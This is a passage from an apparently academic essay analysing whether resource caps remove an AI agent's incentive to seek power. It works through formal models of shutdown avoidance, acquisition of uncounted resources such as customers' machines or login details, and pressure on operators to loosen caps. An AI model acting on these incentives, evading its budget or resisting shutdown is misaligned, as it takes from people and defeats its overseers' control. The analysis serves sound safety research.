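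The formal definition of a cheap lunch is also narrow. It requires every action to return at least the resources put into it. This excludes investments that use energy first and repay it later, even though Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the idea with solar panels. It also excludes purchases, because the money is gone. Investing and buying may still be optimal, but the theorems, which apply most directly to unguarded resources, do not show that they must be.

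Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, extends the charge of premise shifting to this model. He argues that it establishes a claim about tradeoffs between values, which instrumental convergence does little to support. In Theorem 3, for example, the agent takes the neighbour's machines if it cares sufficiently more about documents than about the neighbour. His objection matters a great deal for predicting catastrophe but less for premise 2, because the theorem does show that resources open up better plans and that the agent takes the resources for that reason.

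The wide definition of "resource" causes more difficulty for a budget. Suppose a cap forbids the document-processing agent from gaining any servers. In the model, this means that no action ever returns a new server. The changed model is of the same kind, so Theorem 2 still holds. Some region may contain an uncounted resource, such as more efficient software or a customer's login details, that lets the agent do better than it otherwise could under the cap. If so, and if the other conditions hold, every optimal plan still takes something from that region.

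If the cap covered every resource in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's sense, no action would give the agent new resources, so it would have none to seek. Premise 3, that a cap removes the options, would then be true in the model. But enforcing such a cap would require measuring techniques and information as well as machines.

### When more plans are not worth getting

A simple inequality underlies these results. If every plan in a set *A* also belongs to a larger set *B*, then

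max over *B* of value ≥ max over *A* of value

because the best plan in *A* is still available in *B*. The two sides differ only if *B* contains a plan better than everything in *A*. For the document-processing agent, permission to buy servers adds a better plan if Large has the highest reward, but not if Off does.

The inequality concerns having more plans, but the actions an agent takes to get them may remove other plans or make them worse. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He therefore separates the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. People often conflate the two when they say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to do something.

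The price of the servers is the simplest case. In the example, buying them raised the agent's total from 10 to 25.3, so the purchase is a mistake if they cost more than 15.3. The agent also can't spend that money on other plans, so the new set of plans does not contain the old one and the inequality no longer applies.

Delay has a similar effect, which is why a very impatient document-processing agent did better to keep working. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring better technology or stockpiling resources would only delay the delivery.

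Other agents may also react. Suppose that with probability *q* the operator notices the purchase and switches the agent off during installation. Buying is then worth 1 + (1 − *q*) × 24.3 on average, which is more than 10 only if *q* is below about 63%. Gallow mentions subtler drawbacks. More options take longer to think through, and having more of them than others do can cause resentment and competition.

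Some people have told Gallow that these costs will be small for a superintelligent agent. He replies that a cost is something the agent does not want, so the claim assumes something about the agent's desires. His reply seems right about side effects that the agent might or might not mind, but it is less convincing about time and materials. An agent that can build a server in an hour gives up less than one that needs a month, whatever else it would have done with the time.

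### Resources that buy more resources

Costs can also fall as an agent grows, if what it has already taken pays for taking more. The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models this with an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. People have strengths from 0 to 1, and a person of strength *s* owns *f*(*s*). An AI system starts with nothing. Reaching strength *y* costs it *c*(*y*) and gives it everything that weaker people own, so it is left with

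∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

to use for its goal, which in Gans's story is making paperclips. A little more strength is worth buying as long as the next person's property exceeds the extra cost, that is, while *f*(*y*) > *c*′(*y*). If this holds at every strength, the AI takes everything.

Suppose everyone owns the same amount and the total is 1. If the strength needed to take a share *y* costs *y*², robbing one more person stops being profitable at *y* = 1/2. The AI takes half of everything, spends a quarter of the total on strength and keeps a quarter. If the strength costs only 0.4*y*², robbing one more person always gains more than it costs, so the AI takes everything and keeps 0.6.

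Gans adds that the AI must use resources it has already taken for each increase in strength, so the first step has to require none. He notes that philosophers usually assume the AI manages that step by persuading people or trading with them. The AI also needs a goal that requires more resources, because it leaves the rest if less than the total satisfies its goal.

Here premise 2 holds in a strong form, because resources are the only route to power. A cap on spending would also work. If the AI could spend at most 0.1 on strength at the lower price, it would get no further than *y* = 1/2. This relies on the AI having to buy strength with the capped resource. An AI that could become stronger by learning a better technique would not be held to that limit.

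Gans then changes one assumption, and the AI stops seeking power. In the new version, an AI can improve itself only by building separate, specialised AIs, and gaining power requires one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI then faces the same problem with this specialist that humans face with the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger, have a different goal, and use all the resources, including the paperclip AI's own, to become stronger still. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on, even though more power would be useful.

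Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could escape this problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over what it takes. The specialist could never be certain its work was finished, so it would keep using resources to gain more power. He leaves open whether an AI could instead rewrite itself and remain committed to its original goal. If it could, the earlier result would apply again and the AI might take everything. Gans says he does not intend his reassuring result as a call for complacency.

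### Which forms of power agents converge on

Both models assume a particular kind of environment. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* examines how much one can show without such an assumption. In its model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy yields a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome, and the agent maximises expected utility.

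The agent's utility function is random in a weak sense. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, every range of utility functions has a nonzero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally. Tarsney then defines four ways in which a position *A* can give the agent more power than a position *B*, and proves how a random agent would choose between the two positions.

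| Notion of power | *A* gives more power than *B* if | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | *A* offers every lottery that *B* offers, and others | more likely *A* than *B* |
| Interiority | *A* extends *B*'s range of lotteries in every direction | *A*, with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | the inclusion condition holds after relabelling outcomes | at least as likely *A* as *B* |
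| Permuted interiority | the interiority condition holds after relabelling outcomes | more likely *A* than *B* |

With inclusion, the agent can do at least as well in *A* as in *B*, but its favourite lottery may be available in both, so it may be indifferent between them. With interiority, it can always do better in *A* by taking its best lottery in *B* and moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will therefore accept some risk to reach *A*, though how much depends on its utility function.

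The result for permuted inclusion is weaker because of a counterexample. One position offers outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first position's lottery into one of the second's, so the second position gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 chooses the first position, an agent that prefers outcome 2 chooses the second, and the two preferences are equally likely.

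Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power could give an agent power in the interiority sense, because they help with whatever goals it adopts. But he calls this link tenuous, because it is an idealisation to say that generic resources help with every possible end. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so he expects the inclusion and interiority conditions to hold rarely, if ever.

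An agent can increase its power in his sense without acquiring money, energy or computing power. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from doing nothing, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by choosing to do nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore it. An agent can therefore keep its options open by avoiding shutdown or by learning something, and a cap on servers might affect neither. Premise 2 is too strong if it means that acquiring resources is the only way to keep options open.

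Tarsney's proof that no predictive notion of power can rank every pair of positions uses a case like this one, with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and get each of the other nine with equal probability. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first position, with an expected utility of 1 against 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, with 0.25 against 0.11. The definition of a random agent doesn't specify which kind is more common, so the ranking could go either way. This matters for a budget because which resource is worth having can depend on whether the agent wants to prevent a particular failure or bring about a particular success.

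An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position is better for any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. Tarsney concludes that an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power would be tempted by it unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would greatly set back its goals. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do. A cap that kept near-absolute power out of reach in practice would therefore make these results less useful for predicting the agent's behavior.

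### Options without disempowerment

Gallow uses a similar method but reaches a more sceptical view. He supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random and asks whether it is then more likely to choose some kinds of action than others. He counts the agent as biased towards an action if it chooses that action from a menu of *n* with probability greater than 1/*n*. He finds biases towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds none towards survival, acquiring resources, or improving its own intelligence or technology.

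Gallow argues that having more choices later is not the same as having more resources or power, though the two may coincide in a particular decision. He warns against defining power so broadly that it becomes useful by definition. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful, but free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody concludes that advanced AI systems will collect those.

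Gallow's results and Tarsney's are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Tarsney's result for resources applies when having more of them extends what an agent can do in every direction. Gallow looks for a tendency across all decisions, including those where pursuing resources means giving something else up. Both results are consistent with an agent acquiring resources when doing so is quick, requires giving up little and is unlikely to provoke anyone. Neither gives a reason to think that most decisions are like that.

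They also agree that an agent can gain power without taking it from people. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but leaves the exact conditions to future work. Even then, an agent may want only some of the power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but do not therefore destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

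## What a budget does to the options of an optimal agent

The third premise of the incentive argument is that a cap on resources removes the options that make resources worth acquiring. For an optimal agent in a finite MDP, one can check this exactly by including the cap in the model. The result depends partly on the kind of cap.

### Kinds of cap

Caps differ in what they measure. For the document-processing agent, three caps might look like this:

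| Cap on | Example | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| total spending | at most 100 units of computing power, ever | use all 100 units in one day |
| holdings | never more than one server at a time | run that server forever |
| rate of use | at most 10 units a day | use 3,650 units in a year |

A hard cap limits the agent's resource use in every run, while an average cap limits only its expected use. Under an average cap of 100 units per run, an agent may use 1,000 units in one run out of ten if it uses none in the other nine. Designers often impose an average cap by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each unit it uses, and adjusting the penalty until average use falls to the limit.

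Caps also differ in who applies them. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes limits, which a system imposes on a program, from budgets, which the agent itself reasons about. An operating system imposes a limit when it stops a program for using more than its allotted memory, whatever the program is trying to do. Designers may express a budget in money, time, computing power or risk. Foster warns that a limit enforced only after the agent crosses it may come too late, because the agent may already have spent the money or done something irreversible. He therefore calls for enforcement that predicts how much the agent will use and intervenes before the budget runs out.

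Seeing its budget changes an agent's incentives, because it can then save resources for later and also look for more. An agent that cannot see the limit cannot plan around it, although it may stop abruptly in the middle of a task. Foster says that an agent running low on budget should ideally simplify its approach, accept lower quality, or negotiate for additional resources.

### Adding the meter to the state

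A cap on total spending makes the agent's history matter, which an MDP does not allow: what the agent may do today depends on what it bought last month. The solution is to record the remaining budget as part of the state. Each state then becomes a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is the underlying state, such as Small or Large, and *b* is the reading on the meter. Suppose action *a* in state *s* costs *k*(*s*, *a*) units. The capped environment works as follows:

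- The agent may take the action only if *k*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *b*.
- The meter then falls to *b* − *k*(*s*, *a*).
- The underlying state changes with the same probabilities as it would without a cap.

Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, use this construction to train agents that must ration their interventions, such as doses of insulin for a simulated patient. Before each choice, their system rules out every action that would exceed the remaining budget. They assume that doing nothing uses no budget and is always allowed, so the agent always has a permitted action. They prove that the enlarged state satisfies the requirement for an MDP and that the budget never falls below zero.

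Their experiments also show why it matters what the budget measures. In a simulated warehouse with a budget of 60, one standard learning method averaged about 68 interventions per run without ever exceeding its budget, because the budget limited a cost specific to the warehouse, which need not equal the number of interventions.

Mguni and colleagues also tested two methods that turn the cap into a cost signal. In the warehouse task, these methods met less than 65% of customer demand, while the agent with a hard cap in its state met all of it. They also did badly in the insulin task, but so did a related method without a cost signal, so the researchers do not attribute that result to the cost signal.

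For the document-processing agent, suppose buying servers uses one unit of the budget and other actions use none. If the agent starts in Small with one unit, it can reach five states: Small with one unit left, Installing and Large with none left, and Off with either one unit left or none. If it starts in Small with no units, it can reach only Small and Off. A cap on holdings is simpler to model, because the number of servers is already part of the state and the modeller only has to delete the actions that would exceed the cap. For a daily rate limit, the state has to include how much the agent has used that day.

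### A cap does not raise POWER

Suppose that running out of budget only forces the agent to take an action it could already have chosen, such as complying with the shutdown request, and that the reward depends on the state *s* but not on the remaining budget *b*. Then a cap does not raise the agent's POWER in any state.

To see why, take any policy that obeys the cap. An agent without a cap can copy this policy by keeping its own tally of what it would have spent, taking the same actions, and complying when the tally reaches the limit. It moves between states with the same probabilities and earns the same total, so the best uncapped policy must do at least as well. For every reward function,

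*V*\*(capped, from *s* with *b* left) ≤ *V*\*(uncapped, from *s*)

The copy's choices depend on past spending, but in a finite MDP with discounted rewards, some memoryless policy does at least as well as any policy with memory. The cap changes nothing else in the definition of POWER, so POWER satisfies the same inequality.

With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, a cap that allows no purchases lowers the POWER of Small from 3/4 to 2/3. The POWER of Off stays at 1/2 under any cap, because an agent that is off spends nothing. A cap can therefore reduce the POWER advantage of staying on but cannot increase it, which supports premise 3.

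Refusing to shut down still seeks POWER under the cap. By Turner and colleagues' definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if, on average, it leads to states with at least as much POWER, and 2/3 is more than 1/2. The two values would be equal only if the cap left this patient agent with nowhere to settle except Off.

The condition about running out matters because, without it, a cap can raise the agent's POWER. Suppose an empty meter alerts an operator, who sometimes responds by moving the agent to a machine it could not have bought. Running out then gives the agent access to a state it could not have reached without the cap.

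### The theorems apply to whatever remains

The capped environment is itself a finite MDP, provided that the meter has finitely many readings. Turner and colleagues' theorems therefore apply to it directly. Instead of taking the agent out of their scope, a cap gives them a different environment to describe, with fewer things for the agent to do. (An average cap is different, because no single remaining amount determines which actions the agent may still take.)

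However, the theorems count rearrangements of the rewards among all states, and each meter reading now makes a separate state. An agent that starts in Small with one unit loses no options under this cap, since it never needs more than one purchase. Yet it now has four resting places instead of three, because Off with the unit unspent and Off with the unit spent are different states. If each state has an independent uniform reward, the POWER of Small for a patient agent rises from 3/4 to 4/5, and the share of goals for which it is best to end in Off rises from one third to one half.

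Both changes come from goals that few designers would choose, such as being off with exactly one unit left, and not from anything new that the agent can do. A designer who wants documents processed will normally give an agent a goal that ignores the meter, but rearranging the rewards for such a goal usually produces one that depends on the meter. For example, swapping the reward for Large with the reward for Off with one unit left produces a goal that rewards the two versions of Off differently.

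The proofs pair each goal that opposes a claim with a rearranged goal that supports it. If the agent could not have the rearranged goal, the pair provides no evidence about that agent. Turner and Tadepalli's more general theorem explicitly requires every rearranged setting to be permitted.

The solution is to rearrange rewards only among the underlying states. Swapping the rewards of Large and Off at every meter reading turns one goal that ignores the meter into another such goal. Each option can then be described by a list with one entry per underlying state, which is the total number of days the agent spends there across all meter readings. The theorems' conditions have to hold for these shorter lists.

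With this change, the result that agents maximising average reward tend not to settle in any given resting place also applies to capped agents. If at least three underlying resting places remain within reach, most goals that don't depend on the meter still favour settling somewhere other than Off. When the cap allows no purchases, only Small and Off remain, and these goals split evenly between them. If the agent could also settle on a free server at another hosting company, most of these goals would again favour avoiding shutdown.

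For discount rates below 1, the theorems about single actions require the two sets of options to match in their delays. Under a cap, they must also match in how much of the budget they use. Two routes that mirror each other without a cap may use different amounts, and the budget may then be enough for only one of them. A cap can therefore remove a symmetry on which a theorem depended, or create a new one.

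### More budget is never worse

The next result doesn't depend on symmetries or majorities. For every goal that ignores the meter, at every discount rate, having more budget left is at least as good as having less:

*V*\*(*s*, *b* + 1) ≥ *V*\*(*s*, *b*)

An agent with an extra unit of budget can act as if it didn't have it. Every action it could take before is still available, and if running out would have forced it to shut down, it can shut down voluntarily at the same moment. The extra unit therefore removes no plans, so the earlier inequality for larger sets of plans applies.

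So raising the cap never lowers such an agent's total reward if doing so carries no penalty, though it doesn't always increase it. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 assigned in any order to Small, Large and Off, a reward of 0 for Installing and γ = 0.9, raising the cap from zero purchases to one increases the agent's total by 15.3 for the two goals that assign 3 to Large. The total doesn't change for the other four goals.

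The result is therefore stronger than the theorems about most goals in one way, since it holds for every goal that ignores the meter, but weaker in another, since it doesn't show that an agent will take any trouble to loosen the cap. If loosening took even a day, the four indifferent agents would have no reason to do it, whereas the other two would accept any loss below 15.3. The same reasoning applies to an average cap, since every policy that respects a lower average also respects a higher one.

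The incentive argument faces a serious difficulty because premise 3 treats the cap as a fixed feature of the environment. If the agent can influence the cap, for example by asking its operator for a larger allotment, then it has a reason to try to loosen the cap, which an uncapped agent would not have.

### A fork with seventeen end states

An example with invented numbers shows how a cap can leave most of the tendency to seek power in place. Suppose an average-reward agent must choose one of 17 end states and stay there forever. It can reach eight by buying computing power that the budget counts, and six by gaining computing power that the budget does not count, such as a customer's idle machines. Two more need only the agent's existing allotment, and the last is shutdown.

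If the rewards of the end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best. The probability that the best one falls in a given group is therefore the group's share of all end states. A cap on the counted resource removes the first eight end states. A broader cap would also remove the six that need uncounted computing power.

| Best end state | No cap | Counted route closed | Both routes closed |
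|---|---|---|---|
| bought computing power | 8/17 (47%) | 0 | 0 |
| uncounted computing power | 6/17 (35%) | 6/9 (67%) | 0 |
| existing allotment | 2/17 (12%) | 2/9 (22%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| shutdown | 1/17 (6%) | 1/9 (11%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| either kind of acquisition | 14/17 (82%) | 6/9 (67%) | 0 |

The narrow cap lowers the probability that acquiring computing power is optimal from 82% to 67%, but raises the probability that the uncounted route is optimal from 35% to 67%. This is because the cap removes the best end state for 47% of goals, and for two thirds of those goals the best remaining end state requires uncounted computing power. The other remaining routes become more likely to be optimal in the same proportion, so the probability that shutdown is optimal also nearly doubles.

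Turner and colleagues think that forks of this kind, where irreversible actions lead to separate sets of outcomes, are reasonably common. Under the narrow cap, the six end states that need computing power the cap doesn't count contain two separate copies of the three that involve no acquisition. By Turner and Tadepalli's counting result, acquisition is therefore still optimal for at least twice as many rearrangements of any goal as non-acquisition, leaving out ties, compared with at least four times as many before the cap.

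The cap's effect on the agent's prospects depends on how demanding its goals are. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the cap lowers the agent's expected daily reward only from 17/18 (0.94) to 9/10 (0.90). On average, then, removing the cap entirely would gain the agent just 0.04, and a small penalty or risk would outweigh that. If instead each end state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the cap lowers the expected reward from 0.16 to 0.09, a loss of nearly half.

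The percentages also depend on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If the modeller treated the six uncounted end states as one outcome, the fork would have twelve end states. The uncounted route would then be best for 1/12 of goals before the cap and 1/4 after it. Acquisition would no longer be the most likely choice under the cap, although nothing about the resources would have changed. The theorems provide no rule for how finely to divide the outcomes, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate what a real system would do.

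Only the broad cap removes acquisition altogether. Under that cap, shutdown is still best for just one goal in three, and the agent mostly prefers to keep working within its allotment. This may be good enough if acquisition is the concern, but a budget by itself doesn't make the agent willing to be switched off.

### Running out as a form of shutdown

So far, running out of budget has only stopped the agent from buying things. Many budgets also cover what the agent needs to keep running, so an agent that uses one up stops and enters a terminal state.

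Suppose the document-processing agent uses one unit of computing power for every day that it runs, has ten units, and cannot buy servers. Whatever it does, it will end up in Off within ten days. An agent that maximises average reward is therefore indifferent between complying with the shutdown request today and running until the meter reaches zero, because a few days have no effect on an infinite average. This is the best case for premise 3, since a cap on total spending has completely removed the average-reward agent's reason to avoid shutdown. (If each reading counted as a separate state, Off would become ten resting places, and the theorem would appear to show that most goals oppose complying at once.)

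The result changes if the agent discounts future rewards or can renew its supply. Suppose a day in Small is worth 1 and a day in Off is worth 0. With discount factor γ, running for *n* days is then worth 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

| Plan | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| ten units at full speed | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| ten units in economy mode | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| twenty units at full speed | 8.8 | 18.2 |

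Economy mode here means doing 80% of the work on half the power, so ten units last twenty days. The agent prefers it to working at full speed, and an operator would probably welcome this. But the same goal also makes ten more units worth 2.3 to an agent working at full speed if γ is 0.9, and 8.6 if γ is 0.99. The shadow price, which is the value of one extra unit, rises from 0.35 to 0.90 with the same change in γ.

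Making exhaustion a terminal state therefore gives the agent a reason both to use less and to acquire more, since either delays the end. Which it does depends on how much reward it would give up for each. An operator who makes new supply hard to get can make using less the better plan, but the agent still has a reason to want more. For an average-reward agent, a single source that never runs out would be enough to make it possible to stay in Small permanently again. Every goal that ranks Small above Off would then favour reaching that source before the ten units are gone.

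If a day in Off is worth more to the agent than a day in Small, it complies immediately, whatever the meter reading. With only these two states to rearrange, as many goals favour running as stopping.

### Agents that can lose only what they have

The agents so far spend from an allotment. Some agents also earn, as a trading program does when it invests its profits. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study this case with a model in which the budget rises and falls with the agent's rewards. In each round, the agent chooses an action, sees the outcome and adds the reward to its budget. If a loss would take the budget below zero, the budget becomes zero and the agent stops. After round *t*,

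*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ + max(−*b*ₜ₋₁, *R*ₜ)

An agent with ten units can lose at most ten, however bad the outcome. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, after the rule that protects a company's shareholders from its debts. The principal, the person the agent acts for, may have no such protection.

Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction runs out, the user ends the conversation. A satisfied user adds 10 and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user costs 20 and a very dissatisfied one costs 100. The assistant can choose among three replies:

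| Reply | Possible outcomes | True expected reward | Expected reward with losses limited to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask for more detail | always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| extremely detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But with a budget of 10 and one round left, the loss of 100 counts as only 10 to the assistant. The extremely detailed answer is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so it is the assistant's best choice.

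This agent expects 9 with a budget of ten but only 7 with an unlimited one, because running out cancels a debt it would otherwise have to bear. The result that a cap never makes an agent better off does not apply here. It assumes that running out only forces an action the agent could already take, and this agent had no other way to escape the debt.

The result that more budget is never worse also doesn't apply to this agent, because its reward is the change in the meter. With one round left, its expected further reward is 9 with a budget of 10, 8.5 with 20, and 7 with 50 or more. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that in the final round this value never rises with the budget. It falls here because the agent has more to lose, not because the agent is averse to wealth. Its expected final budget still grows, from 19 when it starts with 10 units to 28.5 when it starts with 20.

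Their general results describe how the budget and the number of remaining rounds affect the agent's choices:

- An agent whose budget covers the worst possible loss in every remaining round maximises true expected reward. The budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches.
- With a small budget and many rounds left, the agent tends to play safe, because even a small chance of running out puts all its later rewards at risk.
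- With a small budget and few rounds left, it tends to gamble, because it has little future to protect and can ignore most of any loss.

For an assistant with a low budget, they find that the risky answer stops being optimal somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. A small budget can thus make the same agent more cautious or more reckless than its principal would like, depending on how far ahead it plans, even though neither tendency is part of its goal.

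Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a simple version on five language models. The prompt gave each model a budget of $1 and a choice of two coins. A silver coin always paid $1, and a golden coin won or lost $10 with equal probability. With three rounds, starting with gold is optimal because the expected final budget is $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver is optimal.

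In the three-round game, all three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3) chose gold when the prompt encouraged long calculation and silver when it called for a quick answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which have no special reasoning training, chose silver. In the ten-round game, every model chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a qualitative check, not as statistical evidence. The prompt also included an instruction to maximise expected returns, so the test shows that the models could find the optimal gamble, but not that they would choose it without that instruction.

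The theory also makes the strong assumptions that the agent has a single resource, knows every probability and plans perfectly. Under these assumptions, two remedies are possible, and each has a drawback.

The principal can change the rewards. Penalising the bad outcome more heavily achieves nothing, because an agent with ten units treats a loss of 10,000 as a loss of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal has to make a safe alternative more attractive. In the example, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral outcome makes asking for more detail the best reply. They prove that such a bonus always works if the safe and dangerous actions share no possible outcomes. The moderate answer does not meet this condition, because it and the extremely detailed answer can both satisfy the user. A bonus of more than 20 for a dissatisfied user would make the moderate answer best, but it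 would reward the assistant for a bad result.

Alternatively, the principal can make the agent plan further ahead, so that its survival matters more to it. By one estimate, the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's future divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability. If the safer action is only slightly safer, the agent may have to plan over a very long period. Planning further ahead also makes new supply more valuable, which gives the agent more reason to acquire resources even though the change was meant to prevent reckless gambles. For the document-processing agent, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the value of ten extra units from 2.3 to 8.6.

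## When a cap shifts acquisition to resources it does not count

A cap can remove an agent's reason to acquire resources, leave it intact, or redirect it towards resources the cap does not count, depending on how the counted and uncounted resources work together. Constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best plan within a limit, describes this dependence exactly.

### The shadow price

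Suppose a policy π earns an expected total *J*(π) and uses *C*(π) units of some resource on average, and a budget requires *C*(π) ≤ *B*. Instead of enforcing the budget, a designer could charge the agent λ for every unit it uses above *B* and pay it λ for every unit it leaves unused. The agent would then maximise

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *B*)

A policy that respects the budget earns at least as much under this scheme as before. So at every price λ ≥ 0, the highest value of *L* is at least the best total under the budget. Under broad conditions, the two are equal at one price, called the shadow price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the rate at which the best value would improve if someone relaxed the constraint.

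If the agent's best plan leaves part of the budget unused, one more unit is worth nothing to it, so the shadow price is zero. A positive shadow price therefore means that the best plan uses the whole budget. This is called complementary slackness, and *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states it for MDPs with limits of this kind. But a fully used budget does not prove that the agent has a use for more, because its best uncapped plan might need exactly *B* units. An agent that plans badly might also use the whole budget on things of little value. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) warns that greedy policies, which take whatever looks best at the moment, can do this.

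Researchers call an MDP with such limits a constrained MDP. The textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 2021; first published in 1999) sets out the theory. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that an exact shadow price exists for limits on expected discounted totals if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit.

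The proof mixes policies. Suppose one policy uses 2 units on average and another uses 6. Some third policy has a visit distribution halfway between theirs, so it uses 4 units and earns the average of their two totals. The best total with a budget of 4 is therefore at least the average of the best totals with budgets of 2 and 6. This means the shadow price of an average cap never rises as the cap loosens.

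Hard caps don't always behave this way. For the goal that made buying servers worth an extra 15.3, an average cap of half a purchase per run lets the document-processing agent buy in a random half of its runs and earn 17.65 on average. A hard cap of half a purchase prevents it from buying at all, so it earns 10. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* calls this kind of difference a randomisation gap. Under a hard cap, one extra unit of budget can also be worthless on its own. If a purchase took two units, an agent with no budget would gain nothing from one and 15.3 from two.

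Engineers already use shadow prices to train systems built on language models. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes agents that answer questions by searching a graph of facts, with caps on the average number of links they retrieve, steps they take and tokens (pieces of text) they process. Each cap has a shadow price, which measures how much accuracy would improve with one more unit of that resource. Training adjusts the prices to enforce the caps, and a higher price for one resource pushes the system towards using less of it.

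### When a slack cap is useful

A cap is slack if the agent's best uncapped policy already fits within it. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) observes that if even the most expensive policy stays within the budget, the shadow price is zero and the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. That condition is stricter than necessary, because a policy that exceeds the cap cannot make it bind if the agent would never choose that policy.

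A slack cap does not change what the agent does, so it cannot have removed an incentive, but it can still be the right design. Suppose processing a day's documents takes 40 units of computing power and the cap is 100. The agent can still do the job, but it cannot carry out a plan that uses 10,000 units, which it might otherwise choose if its designers had described the goal wrongly. Under the intended goal, the agent has no use for more than 100 units, so it has no reason to interfere with the cap. A cap of 30 would limit daily use more tightly, but it would also give the agent a reason to look for ways around it.

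A resource cap works only if the agent can satisfy its goal within it. Even a modest goal may not meet this condition. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that keeps checking its count of paperclips.

The remaining incentive can be very small, though. Suppose a correct job is worth 1,000, the chance of an error is one half before any checks, and each check halves it. After twenty checks, another one is worth about 0.0002, so a cap of twenty has a positive shadow price. But removing the cap entirely would gain the agent only about 0.0005. A designer can therefore accept a positive shadow price if the agent would lose more than it gained by getting around the cap.

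### Substitutes and complements

A binding cap gives an agent a reason to loosen or avoid it. Suppose an agent uses two resources, *x*, which costs 1 per unit, and *y*, which costs 2 per unit. Its budget caps *x* at 9 but does not count *y*.

If the two resources do the same job, they are substitutes. Suppose the agent earns 120 ln(1 + *x* + *y*) before costs, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Without a cap, the agent uses only *x*, the cheaper resource. Another unit of *x* adds about 120/(1 + *x*), which falls to the unit cost of 1 at *x* = 119. With the cap, the agent takes 9 units of *x* and adds *y* until 120/(10 + *y*) falls to the unit cost of *y*, which is 2, at *y* = 50.

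Suppose the two resources are complements, each useless without the other, and the agent earns 120 ln(1 + min(*x*, *y*)) before costs. Without a cap, it buys matched pairs at a cost of 3 each and stops at 39 pairs, where the marginal return, 120/40, equals that cost. With the cap, it can make only nine pairs, so a tenth unit of *y* would be wasted.

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan without the cap | 119 of *x*, 0 of *y* | 39 of each |
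| Best plan with the cap | 9 of *x*, 50 of *y* | 9 of each |
| Total units, before and after | 119, then 59 | 78, then 18 |
| Shadow price of *x* | 1 | 9 |
| Gain from removing the cap | 73 | 76 |

When the two resources are substitutes, the cap removes some acquisition and redirects the rest. It stops the agent from taking 110 units of *x*, and the agent replaces 50 of them with *y*. The agent does not replace the other 60 because *y* costs more. Raising the cap by one unit would save the agent only the difference in cost between the two resources, so the cap's shadow price is 1.

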